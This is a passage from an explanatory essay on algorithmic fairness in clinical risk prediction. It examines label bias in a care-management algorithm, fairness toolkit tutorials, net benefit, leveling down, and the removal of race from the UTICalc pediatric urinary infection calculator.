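E[Ỹ − Y\* | Black] < 0

E[Ỹ − Y\* | white] > 0

Here E means the average, so the label on average understates Black patients' need and overstates white patients' need. Leaving race out of the model does not prevent this, because other features in the data can predict race.

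A toolkit user could audit the score against illness instead by supplying a column that records serious illness, and the same software would then report the 60% in the example. This check requires health data beyond the algorithm's label and predictions. Obermeyer and colleagues could make it because they had diagnoses and laboratory results linked to the scores.

### What changed with a different label

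Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models of their own that differed only in the label, and compared the patients each model ranked above the 97th percentile. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The middle columns give each top group's share of all costs and of all active chronic conditions.

| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black share of top group |
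|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The new model predicted total costs less accurately, but it identified almost as much avoidable cost as the cost-trained model. That seems a small loss for a program meant to prevent medical crises.

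A simulation in the same research produced a larger rise in the Black share, from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The swap used patients' actual conditions, which a model would have to predict, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

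Doctors corrected little of the algorithm's bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the program had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients in each score band who were predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same features and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They were still working toward a version for general use when the research was published.

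The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It omits undiagnosed illnesses, so it probably understates need among people who have trouble getting care. It also does not measure who would benefit most from a nurse's help. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the sickest patients will benefit most.

### AI Fairness 360's medical expenditure tutorial

AI Fairness 360's medical expenditure tutorial teaches users to find and reduce bias in a model that recommends people for care management. Its data come from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US government survey that follows each panel of people for two years. The tutorial compares non-Hispanic whites, labeled "White", with everyone else, labeled "Non-White".

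The tutorial labels people as high-utilization if their office visits, outpatient visits, emergency visits, home health visits and nights in the hospital add up to ten or more. About 17% of people reach ten. Either one long hospital stay or ten routine office visits is enough. The features include diagnoses, self-rated health, insurance coverage, poverty level and race.

In the training data, the rate of high utilization among Non-White people was 0.48 times the White rate. The tutorial trains a logistic regression and a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees). It sets each model's threshold to maximize balanced accuracy, the mean of the true positive and true negative rates. It then applies reweighing, which balances the labels across groups before training, and prejudice remover, which penalizes a model during training when its predictions depend on race. The introduction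 also mentions disparate impact remover, but the code does not run it.

These are the results on people from the same panel whom the tutorial held back from training. All differences are Non-White minus White.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Ratio of selection rates | Statistical parity difference | Average odds difference | Equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.776 | 0.43 | −0.261 | −0.206 | −0.223 |
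| Random forest | 0.764 | 0.49 | −0.219 | −0.139 | −0.114 |
| Logistic regression, reweighed | 0.754 | 0.75 | −0.087 | −0.015 | −0.004 |
| Random forest, reweighed | 0.759 | 0.57 | −0.163 | −0.084 | −0.061 |
| Prejudice remover | 0.688 | 0.84 | −0.057 | +0.052 | +0.148 |

In the tutorial, reweighing barely changed the Theil index, which measures inequality between individuals. For the logistic regression, it rose from 0.092 to 0.097.

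Reweighing nearly eliminated the logistic regression's equal opportunity difference and lowered its balanced accuracy by about two points. The tutorial selects this model for deployment, although its ratio of 0.75 is below the tutorial's target of 0.8. The ratio was 0.81 on the next panel and 0.74 on the one after. Retraining on the newer data raised the ratio on that last panel from 0.74 to 0.83.

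The tutorial calls the prejudice remover model slightly fairer but much less accurate. Its selection rates were more equal, but its true positive rate was 15 percentage points higher for Non-White people than for White people. The average odds difference of 0.052 understates this gap because it averages it with a gap of about four points in false positive rates in the opposite direction.

### What parity on utilization can repair

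The tutorial is meant to demonstrate software, and it does so well. It shows users how to compare several models, check them on later data and retrain them, and in its hypothetical workflow nurses review each recommendation. Visits may also be a better label than dollars, since the same visit can cost very different amounts. But the tutorial uses this label without examining whether the gap in utilization reflects a difference in illness or in access to care.

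Suppose groups E and F were equally ill, with 200 seriously ill people each, but all 200 in group E were heavy users of care and only 120 in group F were. A program with 320 places that chose people by how much care they used would take 200 from E and 120 from F. Equal selection rates would give each group 160 places. If all of those places went to seriously ill people, 80% of the seriously ill in each group would get help, so equal selection rates would remove the difference between the groups even though the program used the wrong label.

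It might not correct which people within group F are chosen. The model still ranks people by their expected use of care, and it uses insurance coverage as a feature. Of two people with the same diagnoses, the one with insurance will probably score higher because insured people see doctors more often. The extra places may therefore go to people who already get care, while equally sick people who don't get care remain unflagged. An equal opportunity difference near zero would not reveal this, because the metric compares only people who used a lot of care.

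Parity is also the wrong target if the groups are not equally ill, and utilization figures alone cannot show whether they are. Kusner and Loftus (2020) argue in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that when a model of health need has no data on access to care, its developers must work out how access might affect costs and how ethnicity might affect access.

Another analysis of the same survey gives some evidence that mitigation can help even with a poor label. In *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), two IBM researchers who also worked on AI Fairness 360, predicted who would be in the top tenth for medical spending. They compared non-Hispanic Black and white people. They trained a logistic regression on one panel, with and without reweighing, and tested it on the next. The table describes the people each model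 selected.

| | White, original | Black, original | White, reweighed | Black, reweighed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group selected | 10.7% | 6.8% | 9.9% | 11.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 4.89 | 5.18 | 4.96 | 4.84 |
| Self-rated physical health (5 is poor) | 3.55 | 3.90 | 3.58 | 3.62 |
| Emergency visits, following year | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Hospital nights, following year | 1.32 | 2.58 | 1.41 | 2.33 |

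Before reweighing, the model selected Black people less often than white people, and the Black people it selected were sicker. Afterward it selected them slightly more often, and most of the health gaps shrank because the Black people added were less sick than those selected originally. Reweighing did much less to narrow the gap in hospital nights, where Black people still had 65% more than white people. Balanced accuracy fell only from just under 73% to a little over 71%.

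Singh and Ramamurthy call their work preliminary and give no margins of error for these figures. They say that measures of health are obviously preferable to spending, but that mitigation is useful as long as organizations continue to focus on spending. That seems right for a hospital that cannot change its vendor's label, but the results of Obermeyer and colleagues make a new label the better option for one that can, since it also changes which people within each group are ranked first.

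Their survey data also show why a better label can be hard to find. Across the whole population, Black people reported slightly fewer chronic conditions than white people (1.8 against 1.97), but worse health and more nights in the hospital. Missed diagnoses could explain this, as could differences in age or severity of illness. A model trained to predict the number of conditions might therefore be less favorable to Black people than one trained to predict hospital nights.

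### Fairlearn's health-care example

Fairlearn's developers also teach with a care-management example, but they start from the research on label bias. The description of their PyCon 2022 tutorial, *Assessing and mitigating unfairness in AI systems*, cites Obermeyer and colleagues as the source of its scenario.

*Ethics in AI*, a walk-through on Laura's Blog inspired by an earlier version of the tutorial, makes the choice of label part of the lesson. It uses about 102,000 hospital records of patients with diabetes to predict who will return within 30 days. In defining the task, it explains that a return to the hospital is a proxy for having needed more help at discharge, and it recommends involving health professionals in the decision. It chooses metrics only after this step. Because it treats a missed patient as the main harm, it compares false negative rates between groups.

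Readmission has some of the same weaknesses as utilization, because a patient who needs to return but cannot get to a hospital gets a negative label. This approach lets students see the label as a choice they can question.

### AEquity and the search for biased labels

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a newer tool that tests for label bias directly. AEquity uses a small part of the dataset to estimate how much data a model would need to learn about each group, whereas most toolkits compare a finished model's predictions with its labels.

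AEquity trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction error falls as the number of training records grows. AEquity uses the curvature of this learning curve to estimate how many records a group needs, and reports the base-2 logarithm of the estimate, called AEq. A difference of 1 in AEq between two groups means one needs twice as many records as the other.

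If Black and white patients with the same label have very different AEq values, the label may mean different things in the two groups, and the developer should consider the available label with the smallest difference. AEquity also calculates a value for the groups combined, which the developer can compare with the separate values to decide whether to collect balanced data or extra data from one group.

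Gulamali and colleagues used AEquity to test the three labels that Obermeyer and colleagues had tried, on a sample of 1,024 patients, half Black and half white. Among patients at high risk by total cost, the AEq values for Black and white patients differed by 0.47, which means one group would need about 1.4 times as many records as the other. With chronic conditions as the label, the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16). These results supported the same label as the earlier research, using about 3% of the data.

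This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which label they hoped to find. The test also presumably used synthetic patient records, since all their data were public and Obermeyer and colleagues had released only a synthetic version. A small AEq difference shows only that the high-risk patients in the two groups are similar by the autoencoder's measure, not that the label measures need.

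The tests on data collection had more mixed results. Gulamali and colleagues trained models to detect nine findings in chest X-rays. They measured bias as the gap between Black and white patients in AUC, the chance that a model scores a random image with the finding higher than a random image without it. Following AEquity's advice on what data to collect reduced these gaps by 29% to 96.5%. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.69 for Black patients and from 0.69 to 0.70 for white patients. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the gap shrank but AUC fell for both groups, from 0.65 to 0.61 for Black patients and from 0.67 to 0.63 for white patients.

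Some of the other figures are hard to interpret. For Black patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, the research reports that the gap in false negative rates fell by 33.3% and the gap in true positive rates by 14.4%. The two gaps should be the same size, and so should fall by the same percentage, because the two rates always add up to 100%.

The last test used a national health survey of 47,261 people to predict deaths. AEquity selected death within five years over death within one year as the label, because the AEq values of Black and white people differed less (0.60 against 1.00). Gulamali and colleagues then prioritized data from Black people, reasoning that the combined AEq value was higher than either group's own. But the reported combined value, 7.00, is higher only than the 6.6 for Black people and equals the value for white people. The final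 comparison changed the label and the data together, so the reported drop of up to 80% in the AUC gap partly compares two different prediction tasks. A clinic that needs to know who is likely to die within a year could not switch to the five-year label just because the groups look more alike on it.

Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that AEquity cannot identify the cause of a bias unless the data contain information about it, and that collecting more data or better labels can be expensive. AEquity can rank the labels a developer already has, but if a hospital's records contain only costs, someone still has to collect a measure of health.

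## Equal error rates imposed on clinical risk models

A clinical model with an accurate label and calibrated scores can still have very different error rates across groups when doctors apply one treatment threshold to groups with different distributions of risk. A toolkit reports this difference as a violation of equalized odds and offers algorithms to remove it. In several experiments on patient data, these algorithms made predictions worse for some groups, and sometimes for all of them.

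### One treatment threshold for two groups

Suppose a clinic offers a preventive drug to anyone with at least a 10% risk of a heart attack. It serves two new groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each. In group A, 500 people have a 5% risk and 500 have a 30% risk. In group B, 800 people have a 5% risk and 200 have a 30% risk. The clinic's risk score is correct for every person, so it is calibrated in both groups, and the clinic treats only the people at 30%. The table shows the number of heart attacks expected without the drug.

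| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, heart attack (true positives) | 150 | 60 |
| Treated, no heart attack (false positives) | 350 | 140 |
| Untreated, heart attack (false negatives) | 25 | 40 |
| Untreated, no heart attack (true negatives) | 475 | 760 |
| Base rate | 17.5% | 10% |
| True positive rate | 86% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 42% | 16% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 30% |

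The clinic treats everyone according to their own risk, but it treats 86% of the people in group A who would have a heart attack without treatment and only 60% of those in group B. In group B, 40 of the 100 heart attacks occur among the many people at low risk, whom the clinic would not treat in either group, compared with only 25 of the 175 in group A. Calibration and predictive parity hold, so equalized odds fails, as the theorem behind the COMPAS dispute requires.

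To raise group B's true positive rate, the clinic would have to treat people in that group who have a 5% risk. All 800 of them have the same score, so the clinic could either treat them all, which would raise the rate to 100%, or pick about 514 at random to match group A's 86%. Either way, the clinic would be giving people in group B a drug that it considers not worth taking for people in group A with the same risk.

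### Net benefit

Net benefit puts a number on what this would cost. It is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives weighted by the odds at the decision threshold, per person assessed:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t ÷ (1 − t)) ÷ people assessed

Here t is the treatment threshold, and the clinic's choice of t determines the weight on false positives. A clinic that sets t at 10% is indifferent about treating people at exactly 10% risk. Among ten such people, one needs the drug and nine do not, so the benefit of one needed treatment must equal the total harm of nine unneeded ones. Each false positive therefore counts as 1/9 of a true positive.

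For group A, net benefit is (150 − 350 ÷ 9) ÷ 1,000, or 0.111. This is equivalent to treating 111 people per 1,000 who need treatment and none who don't. For group B, it is (60 − 140 ÷ 9) ÷ 1,000, or 0.044. If the clinic flags everyone in group B, it adds 40 true positives and 760 false positives, and net benefit falls to (100 − 900 ÷ 9) ÷ 1,000, or zero.

| Policy | Net benefit, group A | Net benefit, group B |
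|---|---|---|
| Treat at 10% risk or above | 0.111 | 0.044 |
| Treat everyone | 0.083 | 0 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 |
| Match the other group's true positive rate | 0.078 | 0.016 |

Treating people according to their own risk is the best policy in the table for both groups. Group B's figure is lower because the group has fewer heart attacks to prevent, not because it is treated unfairly, so the useful comparison is between policies for the same group.

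Some researchers do compare groups directly. Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, studied a model that predicts which surgery patients will still be getting new opioid prescriptions three to six months later. They point out that equalized odds describes a single threshold, so a model can look fair at one threshold and still perform poorly for frail patients at another. They therefore compared groups over thresholds from 0% to 80%, using standardized net benefit, which is net benefit divided by the base rate. Dividing by the base rate does not remove the effect of the risk mix. In the heart attack example, standardized net benefit is 0.63 for group A and 0.44 for group B, so the clinic would also fail a rule requiring equal standardized net benefit.

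The results from Naderalvojoud and colleagues also show that a high base rate can easily be mistaken for a flaw in a model. They tested a model developed at Stanford, where 14.7% of patients had prolonged opioid use, on 397,150 veterans, of whom 34.3% did. They report that the model needed a threshold of about 50% to provide a benefit for patients who had taken opioids before surgery, compared with about 20% for patients in general. Treating everyone has zero net benefit whenever the threshold equals the base rate, as in group B, so the higher threshold may mainly reflect that about half of these patients went on to prolonged use. At lower thresholds, treating all of them is already a good policy, and no model can add much.

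### Why unequal performance can be misleading

The heart attack example illustrates a more general result. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, examined the best possible model, one that gives the true probability of the outcome for people with a given set of features. They asked whether such a model would perform equally well in every group when the groups differ in various ways:

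- The groups have different features, but the same features mean the same risk. The heart attack example is of this kind.
- The same features mean different risks, because something unrecorded also affects the outcome.
- A disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both.
- A disease is equally common but looks different, for instance because its symptoms vary.

The best possible prediction does not guarantee equal performance in any of these cases. Equalized odds is guaranteed only in the third case, where the disease looks the same in both groups, and only if the model does not use group membership. Such a model is not equally calibrated in both groups, because it does not account for the disease being more common in one of them.

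Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a weighted evaluation to the usual comparison. The auditor chooses a variable that might explain a gap and reweights the whole population until that variable has the same distribution as in the group of interest. If the reweighted population and the group have the same true positive rate, the variable explains the gap.

In the heart attack example, the natural variable is the score. The two groups together contain 1,300 people with a score of 5% and 700 with a score of 30%. To imitate group B, the auditor weights them so that the 5% scores carry 80% of the weight and the 30% scores carry 20%. The weighted true positive rate is then 60%, the same as group B's, so the mix of scores explains the entire gap. If people in group B with a score of 5% really had a 10% risk, group B's true positive rate would be 43%, but the weighted rate would be 48%. The remaining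 five-point gap would show that the same score corresponds to different risks in the two groups.

Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on US census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. For a model that predicted incomes above $50,000, differences in people's features explained much of the variation in performance. For one that predicted enrollment in public health insurance, they generally did not, and adding race and ethnicity to the model improved its predictions for nearly every group. In simulations, adding group membership often raised either the true positive rate or the true negative rate while lowering the other, but net benefit improved whenever membership carried extra information. (Whether race belongs in a clinical model is a separate question, which arose with UTICalc, a calculator for urinary infections in young children.)

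Souligne and Subbian (2026) used the clinical toolkit *FairLogue* to audit a model that predicts glaucoma surgery. True positive rates differed by up to 33 percentage points between groups defined by race and gender, but these disparities did not clearly exceed those expected by chance among patients with similar characteristics. They advise caution because race and gender were only weakly related to the outcome in their data.

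A weighted evaluation can also miss problems. If the auditor controls for patients' features, a very poor model that ignores group membership can pass because it is equally poor for similar people in every group. If the auditor controls for the score, a model can pass while making crude predictions for one group. If the data leave out certain patients, both the raw and the weighted comparison can be wrong unless the auditor knows how those patients came to be left out. Pfohl and colleagues also assume that predicting the recorded label accurately serves patients, which was not true of the care-management algorithm.

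### A review of 63 metrics

*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2026) covers 42 studies and 63 metrics. Only 19 of the metrics were designed for health care, and only one, subgroup net benefit, measures clinical utility. Forty-eight compare a model's performance with recorded labels, and 33 depend on a decision threshold. The reviewers suspect that such metrics are common partly because they are easy to compute.

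Their guide to choosing a metric has three questions. The first is whether the recorded labels are an acceptable standard. For a model that recommends prostate biopsies, they probably are, because a biopsy reliably identifies cancer, so comparing error rates or calibration makes sense. If the labels reflect unequal access to care, the guide recommends metrics that ignore them, such as statistical parity. The second question is whether to compare estimated risks or the decisions that follow from a threshold. The third is which aspect of performance matters. For risks, this could be calibration or AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people. For decisions, it could be a particular error rate or net benefit.

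Matos and colleagues suggest that a metric that ignores labels might have exposed the bias in the care-management algorithm sooner. Statistical parity is such a metric, but it would have suggested a bias in favor of Black patients, because the algorithm selected them more often than white patients. A better candidate is conditional statistical parity, which compares selection rates among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. Comparing patients who are equally ill, for example, requires a measure of illness.

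The table gives the review's verdicts on metrics that toolkits commonly offer, and on three that fit its recommendations better.

| Metric | Verdict | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity, impact ratio | Use with caution | Suitable only if selection rates matter, the groups have the same risk and the threshold is appropriate |
| Equal opportunity difference | Use with caution | Report it with the gap in false positive rates; thresholds are often arbitrary |
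| Predictive parity | Use with caution | Report it with negative predictive value, the share of unflagged people who are true negatives |
| Equalized odds, average odds difference | Inadvisable | It is unclear how to combine two rates, and the names can mislead |
| Gap in accuracy or balanced accuracy | Inadvisable | A flawed model can do better than a sound one |
| Calibration within groups | Use with caution | Add a calibration plot for each group and a measure such as AUC |
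| Equal AUC | Recommended | Pair it with a calibration metric |
| Conditional statistical parity | Recommended | The legitimate factor should not interact with group membership |
| Subgroup net benefit | Recommended | There should be a clear clinical rationale |

The review calls equalized odds inadvisable "despite being widely used in the literature". It objects mainly to combining two error rates into one number, since it accepts reporting the same rates side by side. Separate reporting would not resolve the heart attack example, where each rate is misleading even on its own. Pfohl and colleagues give the stronger reason not to make equalized odds a target.

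These verdicts are qualitative judgments, and Matos and colleagues say that even subgroup net benefit needs more testing. In one application they describe, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues predicted type 2 diabetes in 477,558 people in the UK Biobank study. With a 15% threshold for referral to a lifestyle program, a model that included ethnicity had a higher net benefit for Asian and Black people than one without it.

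Researchers do not yet consistently follow this kind of advice. The systematic review *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* found that every included study compared groups, but the studies varied considerably in which metrics they used and how they used them. Matos and colleagues add that few researchers report confidence intervals for fairness metrics, even though some groups are very small.

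### What mitigation does to clinical models

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, carried out an early large test of mitigation on health records. They trained models to minimize

prediction error + λ × difference between groups

where λ sets how heavily the training penalizes the difference. They used versions of the penalty based on statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, and compared whole distributions of scores rather than flags at one threshold. They repeated this for 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient attribute. The penalties caused a nearly universal loss of performance within groups, by several measures. Effects on how well calibration matched across groups were inconsistent. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah concluded that developers should look beyond fairness metrics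 to the causes of health disparities.

In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) tested twelve mitigation methods of the kinds toolkits now offer, alone and in combination. They applied them to seven types of model that predict stroke within two years in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Their data covered 11,160 participants in All of Us, a US research program. They trained the models on patients from six states and tested them on patients from five others at a later date, comparing groups defined by race and gender.

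| | Single methods | Combined methods |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reduced the equalized odds difference | 22.3% | 26.2% |
| Average change in equalized odds difference | +0.072 | +0.163 |
| Average change in AUC | −0.011 | −0.048 |

Most runs therefore failed even on the metric they were meant to improve. The same methods had worked on synthetic data, where single methods cut the difference by an average of 0.018 and combinations by 0.033. But Souligne and colleagues had built each synthetic dataset to contain the kind of bias that a particular method corrects, and developers rarely know which kind is present in real records.

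Reweighing and group-balanced training samples lowered a random forest's equalized odds difference from 0.063 to 0.014, while its AUC fell only from 0.824 to 0.813. Luck may have helped, because this was the best of many runs and the test data contained only about 350 strokes. Some of the reported gains are also doubtful. One combination of methods reportedly reduced a support vector machine's difference by 0.362, which is more than the 0.174 listed elsewhere for that model without mitigation.

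Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, narrowed gaps more successfully. They used US records from 2015 to 2019 to predict which outpatients would stop taking medication for opioid addiction too early. The table shows the gap in false positive rates between ethnic groups, in percentage points. The fairness constraint is the method Fairlearn uses during training.

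| Model | No mitigation | Reweighing | Fairness constraint | Group-specific thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 10.30 | 5.22 | 1.53 | 0.99 |
| Random forest | 7.59 | 1.16 | 7.41 | 2.03 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 8.05 | 3.33 | 4.53 | 0.88 |
| Neural network | 9.52 | 4.28 | n/a | 9.75 |

Nearly all the gaps shrank, though the constraint barely reduced the random forest's gap and group-specific thresholds slightly widened the neural network's. The improvements often came with higher error rates for at least one group. How much those errors matter depends on what happens to flagged patients. Wang and colleagues list possible responses ranging from appointment reminders to more frequent supervision of doses, and a patient would mind an unneeded reminder much less than unneeded supervision.

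*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), a study of chest X-rays, had a better outcome. It reports what share of pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) a model missed in women of different races.

| | White women | Asian women | Black women | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mitigation | 15.9% | 13.6% | 15.4% | 0.023 |
| After mitigation | 14.9% | 13.9% | 14.3% | 0.010 |

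The model missed fewer cases in the two groups where it had done worse, and only slightly more in the third. The initial gaps were small, but the result shows that a developer can sometimes narrow a gap mainly by improving predictions for the worse-off groups.

Alberola, Copado and colleagues (2026), in *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations*, accept a mitigated model only if balanced accuracy falls by no more than 0.05. They calculate that, at the 5% to 6% event rates in their data, a fall of that size could mean missing about 0.5 to 0.6 more events per 100 people assessed, or giving 9 to 10 more false alarms. On a public stroke dataset of 5,110 people, applying Fairlearn's group-specific thresholds to a random forest reduced the combined gap in false positive and false negative rates by 39%, while balanced accuracy fell by only 0.002.

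Their other dataset, from a trial of HIV treatments, shows that a large gap can rest on very few deaths. The model predicted death within a year and missed 75% of deaths among women and 33% among men. The test data contained only 25 deaths, and these rates imply that four were women and that the model missed three of them. Catching one more would have cut the women's miss rate to 50%. Some combinations of attributes produced groups with only one or two members, and the gap reached its maximum possible value. Alberola and colleagues treat such results as a reason to collect more data. They also note that existing toolkits do not check whether the outcome is clinically valid or whether a feature would be available at the time of prediction.

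### Leveling down

Suppose a test detects 90% of cancers in one group, which has 200 cases, and 80% in another. A developer could close the gap by making the test worse for the first group. Lowering that group's detection rate to 80% would reduce the equal opportunity difference from 0.10 to zero, but the test would miss 40 of the 200 cases instead of 20, and nobody in the other group would be better off.

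This is called leveling down. The clinic in the heart attack example could do the same by cutting group A's true positive rate to group B's 60%. It would have to leave 150 people at 30% risk untreated, and 45 of them would have a heart attack.

*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) cites earlier findings of leveling down in image and language models, where mitigation reduced performance for every group, especially the privileged one. It also tested eight mitigation methods on tabular data, the kind that most clinical risk scores use. The results were typically zero-sum, with one group gaining and the other losing. This can be defensible, especially if the group that gains was badly served before. Leveling down is much harder to defend, unless withholding treatment from one group frees up places for another.

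Leveling down, which makes a model less accurate for one group without improving it for another, can reduce the difference between groups just as a real improvement does. To tell the two apart, the developer has to compare each group's error rates before and after mitigation. Fairlearn and Aequitas both calculate error rates by group, so this takes little extra work.

### What an error gap can reveal

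Error rates can still be useful. In a third hypothetical group, G, the true risks are the same as in group A, with 500 people at 5% and 500 at 30%. Because of poor records, the model identifies only 400 of the high-risk people. The other 100 look just like the 500 at low risk, so the model assigns all 600 their average risk of about 9%, and the clinic treats none of them.

The scores are still calibrated, since 9% of the people with the lower score and 30% of those with the higher score would have a heart attack. Predictive value (30%) and the base rate are the same as in group A. A weighted evaluation that controls for the score would show no problem. But the true positive rate is only 69%, compared with 86% in group A, and net benefit is 0.089 instead of 0.111, so the error gap correctly indicates a problem. The remedy is to collect better records for group G, whereas lowering the threshold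 would mean treating 500 people at 5% risk to reach 100 at 30%.

Under-diagnosis can also produce a gap in false positive rates. If doctors rarely test one group for a disease, some people the model flags will have the disease but be labeled negative, and the toolkit will count them as false positives. Equalizing the rates would then remove flags from some of the people who most need a test.

In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should publish a model's results for each group, much as a drug comes with a package insert. They found that a model that sorts emergency patients by urgency performed worse for some age groups, and when they checked the records by hand, they found that about 30% of the labels were wrong. They suggest that a model with known weaknesses can still help patients if doctors know when to distrust it and developers work to improve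 it for the groups it serves poorly.

In their model of deaths in intensive care, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes the tradeoff between predictive value and true positive rate, was 0.45 for Black patients and 0.62 for white patients. This measure tends to be lower when the outcome is rarer, so Matos and colleagues advise against comparing groups by it. Here, 9% of Black patients died, compared with 13% of patients overall. AUC, which does not depend directly on the base rate, differed much less, at 0.86 for Black patients and 0.89 for white patients. Some of the gap may still be real, since Roller and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in performance between the two groups.

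In *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025) traced a gap in true positive rates to how they had defined circulatory failure. Their model predicts circulatory failure in intensive care up to 12 hours ahead. They had no direct record of the condition, so they defined it by high blood lactate and an arterial pressure below 65 mmHg. The model caught only 48% of these events in neurological patients, far less than in other patients. Doctors often give neurological patients drugs that keep their blood pressure high, so a cutoff of 65 mmHg was too low to identify circulatory failure reliably in this group.

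Raising the cutoff for these patients by 10 mmHg increased the true positive rate to 63%. Recalibrating the scores and training separate models had not helped. Part of the increase may come from the new definition, which presumably changed which events counted in testing as well as in training. Even so, looking for the cause of the gap led to a more sensible label, while the usual mitigation methods would have left the faulty label in place.

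### A minimum standard for every group

Hoche and colleagues distinguish two goals for mitigation. The egalitarian goal is to minimize the difference in performance between the best-served and worst-served groups. The maximin goal is to make performance for the worst-served group as good as possible, and it can take the form of a minimum standard that every group must meet. In their intensive care model, they chose to improve predictions for neurological patients even though predictions for respiratory patients became slightly less accurate.

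A minimum standard for each group gives a hospital no reason to equalize error rates by making a test worse for the better-served group. Suppose a hospital requires the cancer test in the earlier example to detect at least 85% of cases in each group. The test meets this standard in the first group but detects only 80% of cases in the second. Lowering detection in the first group to 80% would leave both groups below the standard, so the hospital has to improve detection in the second.

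Matos and colleagues also favor setting a minimum acceptable performance over insisting on parity. They note that a drop in AUC from 0.90 to 0.80 can have very different clinical implications from a drop from 0.70 to 0.60, although the gap is the same. But they warn that a group that benefits from a model can still lose out over time, since a group whose predictions start out less accurate may be the first to suffer as the model ages. A hospital that adopts a minimum standard therefore still has reason to monitor gaps between groups.

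Hoche and colleagues propose judging whether a gap is tolerable by its size, how many people it affects and how serious the errors are. By their count, the intensive care model missed 23 more circulatory failures per 1,000 male patients than per 1,000 female patients, a difference they thought could be acceptable. Others might disagree, given how dangerous circulatory failure is. Hoche and colleagues also say that if mitigation would push performance below the usual standard of care, the hospital should not use the model, or should restrict it to patients for whom it works well.

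The choice of measure matters as much for a minimum standard as for parity. If the clinic in the heart attack example had to reach a true positive rate of 80% in each group, group B would fail, and the clinic could comply only by treating people at 5% risk. A standard based on net benefit would avoid this problem by requiring the model to do better in each group than treating everyone or treating no one. The clinic's policy meets that standard in both groups. Its net benefit is 0.111 in group A, where the better alternative scores 0.083, and 0.044 in group B, where the better alternative scores zero.

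## The urinary infection calculator that dropped race

UTICalc is an online calculator that helps doctors decide which feverish babies and toddlers to test for a urinary tract infection (UTI). Until 2022, one of its predictors was whether the child was Black. After the developers replaced race with other information, its true positive rates for Black children and other children became much more similar. But Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, calculated that the change made almost no difference to the expected outcomes of care. They concluded that a model's predictions can become fairer without improving patients' outcomes. That can happen, but their data are too weak to show that it happened here.

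### Two decisions and two thresholds

About 7% of feverish children under two who come to an emergency department have a urinary tract infection, which can damage the kidneys if untreated. Fever is often the only symptom. Children this young can't provide a urine sample on demand, so getting one quickly means passing a catheter into the bladder. Nader Shaikh, a pediatrician who helped develop UTICalc, calls the procedure traumatic in Madhusoodanan's *How scientists are subtracting race from medical risk calculators* (2021).

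UTICalc has two stages, each with its own logistic regression. The first estimates the risk of a UTI from what a doctor can learn without a urine sample, and recommends a catheter if the risk is 2% or more. At that threshold, a doctor accepts up to 49 unneeded catheterizations to find one infection. The second stage adds the results of the urine test and recommends antibiotics if the risk is 5% or more.

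The inputs to both versions in the table include whether the child is under 12 months old, has a fever above 39°C, has another likely source of fever, and is a circumcised boy (circumcised boys get few UTIs).

| | Version 1 (2018) | Version 3 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Other predictors | Race (Black or not) | Previous UTI; fever for 48 hours or more |
| True positive rate, first stage | 95% | 96% |
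| False positive rate, first stage | 65% | 65% |
| True positive rate, second stage | 96% | 92% |
| False positive rate, second stage | 7% | 6% |

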